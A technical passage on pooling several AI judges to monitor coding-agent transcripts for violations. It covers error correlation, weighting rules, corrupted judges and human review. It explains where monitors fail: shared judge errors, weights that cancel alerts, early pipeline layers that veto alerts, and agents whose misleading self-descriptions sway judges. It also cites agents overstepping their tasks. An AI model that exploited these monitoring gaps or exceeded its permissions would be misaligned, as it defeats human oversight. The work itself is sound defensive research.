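
### How much diversity helps

Error correlations can be even higher than Kohli's. In JudgeMoE's panel of six small models, the average was 0.78, which makes the six worth 1.23 independent judges. The three judges that Liu and colleagues kept for a smaller panel averaged 0.71, which makes them worth 1.24, so by this measure the other three added nothing. But these correlations probably overstate the overlap, because Liu and colleagues defined an error as the difference between a judge's score and the human score, so any noise in the human score becomes part of every judge's error.

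An easy way to enlarge a panel is to run the same models with different prompts. Liu and colleagues expanded a panel of two models to six judges this way. The average error correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the effective number of independent judges increased only from 1.11 to 1.15.

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement would occur among any test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from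 the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges to 1.93.

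Even a real reduction in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two judges miss violations at rates m₁ and m₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same violation at a rate of

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two judges that each miss 10% of violations would both miss the same 1% of violations if their errors were independent, and the same 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce the 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each judge's miss rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%.

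The correlations in this example come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, who read 15 open models' judgments of true and false claims from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. So a team choosing a second judge should usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

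Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reaches a similar conclusion from 67 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat using the best one unless the system had a good way to choose a model for each question. A combination that must pick one of the models' answers fails whenever all of them are wrong. The same limit applies to a logarithmic pool on a yes/no question if the weights are non-negative and there is no intercept, because a weighted sum of log-odds that all have the wrong sign also has the wrong sign. Every model was wrong on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions, more than twice the 2.3% that a statistical model of their correlations predicted. Estimates based on correlations may therefore understate the failures that matter most, those in which every model is wrong.

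When judges make the same mistakes, a majority vote can miss right answers that some of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which made it hard for the others to outvote them.

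People's opinions may be more independent of one another than those of AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, although the estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

### Modelling the shared errors

Some recent methods estimate shared errors without labels. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each judge's score reflects both the item's true quality and hidden factors, such as length, that influence several judges at once. It estimates these factors from the relationships among the judges' scores. It then takes the strongest shared factor to be quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

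On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE's average error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a plain average. Zhao and colleagues emphasise a reduction of up to 26.8%, which is relative to majority voting. They used 11 to 20 small models as judges, so the gains may differ for stronger models.

Assuming that the strongest factor is severity is risky in monitoring. If serious violations are rare, the judges' scores may rise and fall together mostly for other reasons, such as how long or technical the transcripts are, and CARE could treat one of those as severity. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right factor. That would require some labels, but fewer than estimating every judge's weight.

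In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) instead give each pair of judges a number for how strongly their votes go together. If these numbers are the same for violations and harmless cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If they differ, the rule also needs a term for each pair.

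They show that a rule based only on each judge's own error rates can remain worse than the best rule, however many judges one adds. In their example, the judges lean mildly towards "no" on harmless items. On violations they agree strongly, usually on the right answer but sometimes on the wrong one, so strong agreement in either direction indicates a violation. A logarithmic pool can't use this pattern, because it only adds up the judges' log-odds.

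The simpler version may be enough in practice. With six judges on three tasks, it was right 88%, 77% and 64% of the time, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. Adding the pair terms gained another two to four points. These gains are larger than those Kohli found, but they are over other ways of combining votes, not over the best single judge.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a simpler check that can prove some shared errors exist. A team could ask two judges whether an agent stayed within its permissions and, separately, whether it exceeded them. If both judges answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. In the researchers' experiments, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors the models shared. It missed the rest because both judges accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent.

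### What correlation implies for the sum of the weights

Minimum-variance weights sum to one by construction, so they don't show how far the pool should go beyond an average. For that, suppose n equally reliable judges give calibrated log-odds, starting from even odds of a violation. Suppose also that their log-odds follow normal distributions with the same spread whether or not there was a violation, and that r is the correlation between any two judges once one knows the truth. Bayes' rule then gives

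combined log-odds = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), so the weights sum to n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the effective number of independent votes. This amounts to extremising by a factor that depends on the correlation. For A, B and C, it gives:

| Error correlation | Sum of the weights | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.991 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 1.69 | 0.935 |
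| 0.78 (JudgeMoE's average) | 1.17 | 0.864 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.829 |

The published correlations give only an approximation here, because Kohli measured them between votes and Liu and colleagues between scores. Kohli's unanimous items allow a rough check. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.73. When all nine agree, weights that sum to 2.18 predict that they are right 83% of the time, and weights that sum to nine predict 99.9%. They were actually right 90.9% of the time, which corresponds to a sum of about three, much closer to 2.18 than to nine. The sum may be higher than 2.18 because judges agree more often on easy items.

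For a panel as correlated as JudgeMoE's, a team without labels could justify weights that sum to only slightly more than one, and a lower sum if the judges are overconfident.

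## How far an oversight decision depends on the weights

Judges A, B and C put the probability of a serious violation at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the system alerts a human at 0.75. In the logarithmic pool, equal weights give 0.829 and minimum-KL weights give 0.783, so both trigger an alert, but maximum-entropy weights give 0.60 and don't. If the team raises the alert threshold to 0.80, only equal weights, of these three rules, still trigger an alert. At that threshold, even two priors that treat the judges identically lead to different decisions, since Dirichlet(1,1,1) gives 0.817 and Dirichlet(1/10,1/10,1/10) gives about 0.79.

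All of these rules use the same three numbers, so whether anyone reads the transcript depends only on the choice of formula. A few simple calculations show how much a particular verdict depends on that choice.

### Checks on a single transcript

With non-negative weights that sum to one, the pooled probability can fall anywhere from the judges' lowest probability to their highest, here 0.60 to 0.95. If the alert line is outside this range, no choice of weights can change the verdict. Carvalho and colleagues ran a similar check on their bowhead whale model. They fixed the weight at several values, including 0 and 1, and the results hardly changed, which explains why they could learn so little about the weight from the data. They object that trying many sets of weights becomes impractical as the number of experts grows. Yes/no verdicts avoid this problem because the range can be read directly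 from the lowest and highest probabilities.

Using the range means treating all the weight on C as no less reasonable than equal weights. Adding a judge can widen the range but never narrow it, so a large panel's range will often extend to both sides of the decision threshold. The range can also be narrow because the judges share a mistake, for example if all three misread the same command and give 0.90.

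A finer measure is the share of all possible weights that would reverse the verdict. Each set of weights can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners give all the weight to A, B or C. The pooled log-odds change linearly across the triangle, so the weights that produce exactly the alert threshold of 0.75 (log-odds of 1.099) form a straight line that cuts off C's corner. Along the side from C to A, the log-odds rise from 0.405 to 2.944 and reach 1.099 after 27.3% of the distance. Along the side from C to B, they reach it after 70.7%. The cut-off corner therefore covers 0.273 × 0.707 = 0.193 of the triangle, so 19.3% of all weights cancel the alert.

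| Alert line | Verdict with equal weights | Share of weights that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Alert | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | Alert | 19.3% |
| 0.80 | Alert | 38.6% |
| 0.90 | No alert | 14.1% |

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) used random weights similarly, ranking four safety judges by a weighted sum of three penalties under each of 2,000 sets of weights drawn from Dirichlet(1,1,1). GPT-5.4-mini came first in almost every draw. Which judge came last depended mostly on how the analysis counted Gemini-Flash's unreadable replies, which no check on the weights would have revealed.

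The 19.3% figure assumes that all sets of weights are equally plausible, so it is not the chance that the alert is wrong. Under Dirichlet(1/10,1/10,1/10), it rises to about 32%. If the team adds a copy of A to the panel, it falls to 5.3%, because random weights then tend to favour A's opinion. The alert would then look much more secure, even though the copy adds no new information about the transcript.

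The next table leaves out one judge at a time and reapplies each rule to the other two.

| Rule | All three judges | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.829 | 0.710 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Minimum KL | 0.783 | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.800 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the first two rules produce an alert only if judge A is included. Under maximum entropy, the team could stop running A or B without changing the panel's result, so both count as discarded. Removing C would produce an alert.

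Leaving out one judge at a time can miss the influence of near-copies. With two copies of A on the panel, removing either one gives a pooled probability of 0.829, which still triggers an alert, but removing both gives 0.710. The check also measures a judge's influence on one transcript, not its quality, so a team needs labelled cases to find out whether a judge helps. In Kohli's panel, the three judges whose removal lowered accuracy included the two most accurate.

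The effective number of weighted judges is the easiest check to log, but also the easiest to misread. In the survival example, it is 1.08 for the published minimum-KL weights (0.04, 0.96, 0 and 0), which doesn't reveal that weights without the dominant expert can give the same pool. It is about 4 for the average weights under the hierarchical priors, but averaging hides how lopsided the individual draws were.

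A team can also rule out extreme weights in advance. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which rates interface designs with a panel of simulated users, uses mild weights so that a dissenting member still affects the result. If A, B and C must each have a weight of at least 0.20, the range of the pooled probability shrinks from 0.60–0.95 to 0.752–0.893, and every permitted set of weights triggers the alert at 0.75. If the minimum is 0.19, some permitted sets don't trigger it. The choice of minimum is a matter of opinion, but the person who makes it can state and defend it.

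These checks all hold the judges' probabilities fixed. The equal-weight pool is only 8 percentage points above the alert line. RAND, an American policy research organisation, measured average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for AI graders of open-ended answers. That was a different task, but errors of that size could reverse this verdict whatever weights are used.

### Why oversight differs from asking experts

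Most of the weight rules come from work in which a statistician combines a few experts' opinions to estimate one quantity, where overestimates and underestimates usually matter about equally. For an alert decision, however, a missed violation may be far worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the alert threshold should be 0.10, and every rule triggers an alert for A, B and C.

The rules then disagree about other transcripts. If the judges give 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, equal weights in the logarithmic pool give 0.084, which doesn't trigger an alert. Minimum KL gives 0.133 and maximum entropy gives 0.30, both above the alert threshold. Equal weights were the most likely to trigger an alert on the first transcript but are the least likely here. A team therefore can't pick the more cautious rule once and keep it, because which rule is more cautious depends on the threshold.

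The statistician in the survival example could look at four weights and notice that three were zero, but nobody can do that for every session of a busy coding agent. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts for human review, many of them from deliberate tests. If a choice of weights changed the verdict on one session in a thousand, it would affect 10,000 of every ten million sessions, about ten times the total number of those alerts.

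Those errors would not cancel out. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites studies in which AI graders had systematic biases, and concludes that a team must check a grader's reliability on the specific task. If the weights favour a judge that overlooks a certain kind of deletion, the panel will overlook that kind every time.

The best judge also changes with the case. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, tested 16 models on 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. Apollo inserted failures such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions into real sessions, and each model rated their severity from 1 to 10. The rank correlation between a judge's ratings and the reference ratings varied by up to about 0.15 between kinds of failure. Most judges' ratings matched the reference best for deletions and worst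 for cases where the agent ignored instructions.

Two of Apollo's examples show this effect on a panel. In one, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent committed a website token to a file while correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. The table gives the ratings of three models that Apollo recommends as a panel, and the combined scores calculated from them.

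| Case | Reference | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production pipeline | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.0 | 6 | 7 |
| Public token | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 | 7 |

With an alert threshold of 7, the mean and the median both miss the first case, as does any weighted average that doesn't give GPT-5.5 all the weight. But GPT-5.5 is the furthest from the reference on the second case, where giving it all the weight would cause a false alarm, so no fixed set of weights gets both cases right at that threshold. A threshold of 6 would work for the mean, which suggests that these judges' tendency to score too low does more harm here than their weights.

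Finally, an AI judge, unlike an expert estimating how long a machine will last, reads a transcript that consists largely of the agent's own words, and the agent's description of its work may influence the verdict. *VoirDire* (2026) measures how far each judge's scores move when a text is rewritten in ways that should not matter. Judges whose scores moved more tended to be less reliable, though how strongly varied between datasets. *VoirDire* generally gives these judges lower weights, sometimes negative ones. A team can run this test before labelling any cases, which makes it a better basis for weights than the spread of a judge's distribution.

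### How published systems combine judges

Most systems in use give the judges equal weight. Apollo Research takes a plain average. The best single model in its test, Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, and adding GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.92. That gain is an upper limit, because Apollo chose the best trio using the same data on which it reported the trio's score. Other AI models produced the reference ratings, so the test measures agreement with those models more than correctness. Averaging different models consistently beat asking one model several times, because repetition doesn't remove a model's own bias.

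Microsoft's *Grader*, a tool for scoring agents' transcripts, sends each transcript to several judges and combines their scores by the mean (the default), the median, the lowest score or a majority vote. None of these methods uses weights. The tool also records how far apart the scores were and keeps each judge's score and reasoning, so a reviewer can see disagreement that the combined score doesn't show.

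If a judge fails or returns an invalid reply, Microsoft's tool gives it a weight of zero by dropping it and combining the rest. The log records which judge was dropped and why. Other systems replace the missing answer with a number, which can change the verdict. If C's reply is unusable and the panel pools only A and B with equal weights, the result is 0.897. Entering 0.5 for C, as Afrin and Shihab did with unusable replies, gives 0.809. If the software records C's probability as 0 and then raises it to 0.001 to avoid infinite log-odds, the result is 0.298, which is too low to trigger the alert.

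The method of combining judges matters even without explicit weights. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models' legal advice, uses the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result on its own. It excludes judges made by the same company as the model under test, and if only two judges remain, it takes their mean. *DLawBench* also compares the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two measures that needed the most professional judgment, switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

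OpenAI relies on a sequence of checks instead of a pool. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer consists of probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. This saves money if the expensive layers only receive suspicious cases. But if each layer passes on only what it classifies as suspicious, an early layer can veto an alert before the later ones examine the case. The thresholds between layers then affect the decision as weights do in a pool.

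### When a judge is broken or corrupted

Acharya and colleagues, in a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, study what happens when some of a panel's scores are badly wrong. They assume that each judge usually gives a score centred on the truth but sometimes gives an arbitrary one. If judge i fails at a rate of αᵢ and its failed scores average μᵢ, then the mean of N judges is off by

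[α₁(μ₁ − truth) + … + α_N(μ_N − truth)] / N

Adding good judges reduces the error, but μᵢ can take any value, and an extreme enough one can cancel the reduction. This is why the bias is called unbounded.

The bias in a plain average of probabilities is bounded, because one judge in three can move the average by at most a third. The logarithmic pool is more exposed to bias because it averages log-odds, which have no limit unless the team sets one. The problem the theorem describes therefore applies more directly to this pool than to the averages most panels use.

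Their remedy, RoPoLL, replaces the mean with the geometric median. When each judge gives several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' points. It can detect an unusual combination of scores even when each score is plausible alone. When each judge gives only one probability, it is the ordinary median, which is 0.80 for A, B and C.

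The experiments used 13 open models with 4 to 675 billion parameters on three sets of AI answers with reference scores. Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three judges and replaced between 0 and 50% of the individual scores with bad ones, which were zeros, reversed scores, random extremes, or values far outside the scale.

Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes. On one dataset, a panel of three small models then had a typical error of 1.18 with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest model alone had an error of 1.55, but 30% of its scores were corrupted too, so this doesn't show that three small models beat a large one with uncorrupted scores. When the researchers used zeros or reversed scores instead, RoPoLL and the mean stayed within about 0.3 of each other. They call this difference negligible, although it is as large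 as RoPoLL's advantage with random extremes.

The most dramatic result should be read with caution. With wild values in 40% of the scores, the mean had an error of 4,951 and RoPoLL had an error of 9.2. Both results are useless on a scale that ends at 4, and a simple check that rejects scores outside the scale would have prevented most of the error.

The case for a median holds even without that result, because a median protects against a common fault, unreadable replies, and adds little error. In the same experiments, unreadable replies occurred naturally in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and in up to 33% for the smallest model. When Acharya and colleagues did not alter the scores, using RoPoLL instead of the mean raised the error by at most 6.4%, and usually by about 1%.

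The next table shows what one corrupted judge does to the alert if the software limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

| Rule | No corruption | C reports 0.001 | A reports 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.829 | 0.298 | 0.154 |
| Minimum KL | 0.783 | 0.584 | 0.467 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Median | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

When C fails, only the median still raises the alert. If A fails instead, the median drops to 0.60 and no longer raises it, because the two working judges disagree about whether the case is above the alert threshold.

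With three judges, the median can go badly wrong once two of them fail. If failures are independent, at least two judges fail on 0.3% of transcripts when each fails on 3.4%, and on 22% when each fails on 30%. With nine judges that each fail on 30%, a majority fails on about 10%. But independence is a poor assumption if the cause is in the transcript or the prompt, because all the judges read the same text. A misleading account of the agent's work or a bug in the prompt could sway most of the panel at once, and then no way of combining the answers will help.

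### What a panel can establish without labels

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines what we can learn from judges' scores without knowing how good the judges are. It considers ranking AI models by the quality of their answers, but the same reasoning applies to ranking agents by how often they break the rules.

Suppose a judge says yes or no, and flags 20% of agent X's transcripts and 10% of agent Y's. Each figure mixes real violations with false alarms:

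share flagged = violation rate × detection rate + (1 − violation rate) × false-alarm rate

If the judge detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, the true violation rates are 20% for X and 6.7% for Y. If it detects 50% and wrongly flags none, they are 40% and 20%. X is worse in both cases, and we can be certain of this order without knowing the true rates, as long as the judge behaves the same way towards both agents and does better than chance. Vossler and colleagues prove this for unlimited data. If judges may treat their own answers differently from others', two judges and four models are enough to recover the order.

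This guarantee no longer holds with a third level. Suppose a judge rates 45% of X's transcripts as minor violations and 5% as serious, and 28% and 12% of Y's. Counting a minor violation as one point and a serious one as two, X averages 0.55 and Y 0.52 if the judge is always right. If the judge instead mistakes half of all serious violations for minor ones, the true share of serious violations is 10% for X and 24% for Y, the averages become 0.60 and 0.64, and Y is the worse agent. Both possibilities fit the judge's scores equally well, so having it rate more transcripts would not show which agent is worse.

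Adding judges or choosing better weights can't, in general, settle the order of the cases. Deciding whether a pooled probability of 0.80 should trigger an alert is harder because it requires the actual probability, not just the order. Estimating that probability requires labelled cases or an assumption about the judges.

Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a ranking survives different assumptions. They start by assuming that each judge treats every model alike and is moderately good. They relax the first assumption step by step, then restore it and vary the judges' assumed quality. One can rely on the ranking if it holds throughout. Otherwise, one needs labels or better knowledge of the judges.

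They tried this on five datasets. Changing the assumed quality of the judges made almost no difference to the rankings. Allowing judges to treat models differently also changed little on three datasets, where the new rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with the original ones, but on the other two the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.86. The assumption that a judge behaves the same way whatever it is judging is therefore the more worrying one, and Apollo's examples also cast doubt on it.

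The next table shows how often 95% intervals for a model's rank contained its true rank. The bootstrap, a standard method, accounts only for the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions.

| Dataset | Bootstrap | Allowing for uncertain judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 73% | 92% |
| MTBench | 100% | 100% |

Even the better method's coverage falls well short of 95% on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Its better coverage came mainly from wider intervals, and its rankings improved less. They correlated more closely with the true ranking than the bootstrap's did on four of the five datasets (0.940 compared with 0.884 on MMLU Pro, for example) and slightly less closely on GPQA (0.916 compared with 0.922). Vossler and colleagues deliberately chose two weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini,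 for the first three datasets, so current models should need less correction. But the bootstrap's narrow intervals show that reporting a panel's verdict as though the judges were perfect can overstate its certainty.

### A range, a reviewer or a median

If the alert threshold lies outside the judges' range, the team can decide whether to alert without choosing a weight rule. Otherwise, the team can report "0.60 to 0.95, with 0.829 at equal weights", which takes almost no computation and, unlike a single number, shows how much the result could vary with the weights. This format suits a weekly report or a comparison of two agents, but not an automatic alert, because the system must either send one or not, and a reader who gets hundreds of wide ranges will soon ignore them.

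Sending the case to a person is the most reliable solution and the most expensive. A split case can often wait until morning, so the reviewer need not be woken. An alert line of 0.75 treats a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss, so let a miss be a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 3. With equal weights, sending the alert has an expected loss of 3 × 0.171 = 0.51. With minimum-KL weights, sending it has an expected loss of 0.65, and with maximum-entropy weights, not sending it has an expected loss of 0.60. A review that settles the question avoids these losses. The three rules disagree about the alert, but under all of them a review is worthwhile if its expense is less than about half the loss from a missed violation and the delay does no harm.

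There may be too many such cases for people to review. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three open models to judge about 280,000 answers on safety and other benchmarks, and they were unanimous on only 22%. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so these judges agreed less often than chance unless many of the labels had more than two options. The smallest judge had only 4 billion parameters, and stronger judges should agree more often. But if judges were unanimous on only 22% of transcripts, sending every split to a person would mean 7,800 reviews for every 10,000 transcripts, or 1,300 hours at ten minutes each.

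A team can limit its reviews to cases where the judges fall on both sides of the alert line and a substantial share of the candidate weightings would reverse the verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead ranks cases by how uncertain the panel is, how poorly each judge's answer matches the one predicted from the other judges' answers, and how much the answers change when the case is presented differently. The ranking needs no labels, but it compares judges with their consensus, so it may miss cases where they all make the same mistake. Reviewing a small random sample of unanimous verdicts would catch some of those. The reviews also provide labels for learning better weights.

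The median is the best default when the main worry is a broken judge. It does little harm when all the judges work, and a team can explain it in one sentence. But it ignores a judge that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose one judge detects a violation and gives 0.99, while the others miss it and give 0.20 and 0.10. The median is 0.20, compared with 0.58 for the equal-weight logarithmic pool. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, reports a similar problem with averaging. It found that judges disagreed systematically, and that averaging was the wrong response when one was an outlier on the most safety-critical cases.

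No formula can determine from the three probabilities whether the judge at 0.99 has found something or misread the transcript. Adding judges is a poor way to find out, since expanding Kohli's panel from three judges to nine raised its effective number of independent votes only from 1.69 to 2.18. A team that uses the median should therefore also send a case to a person whenever a single judge is very confident of a serious violation. The team should ask that judge to cite its evidence, so the reviewer can check one passage instead of the whole transcript.
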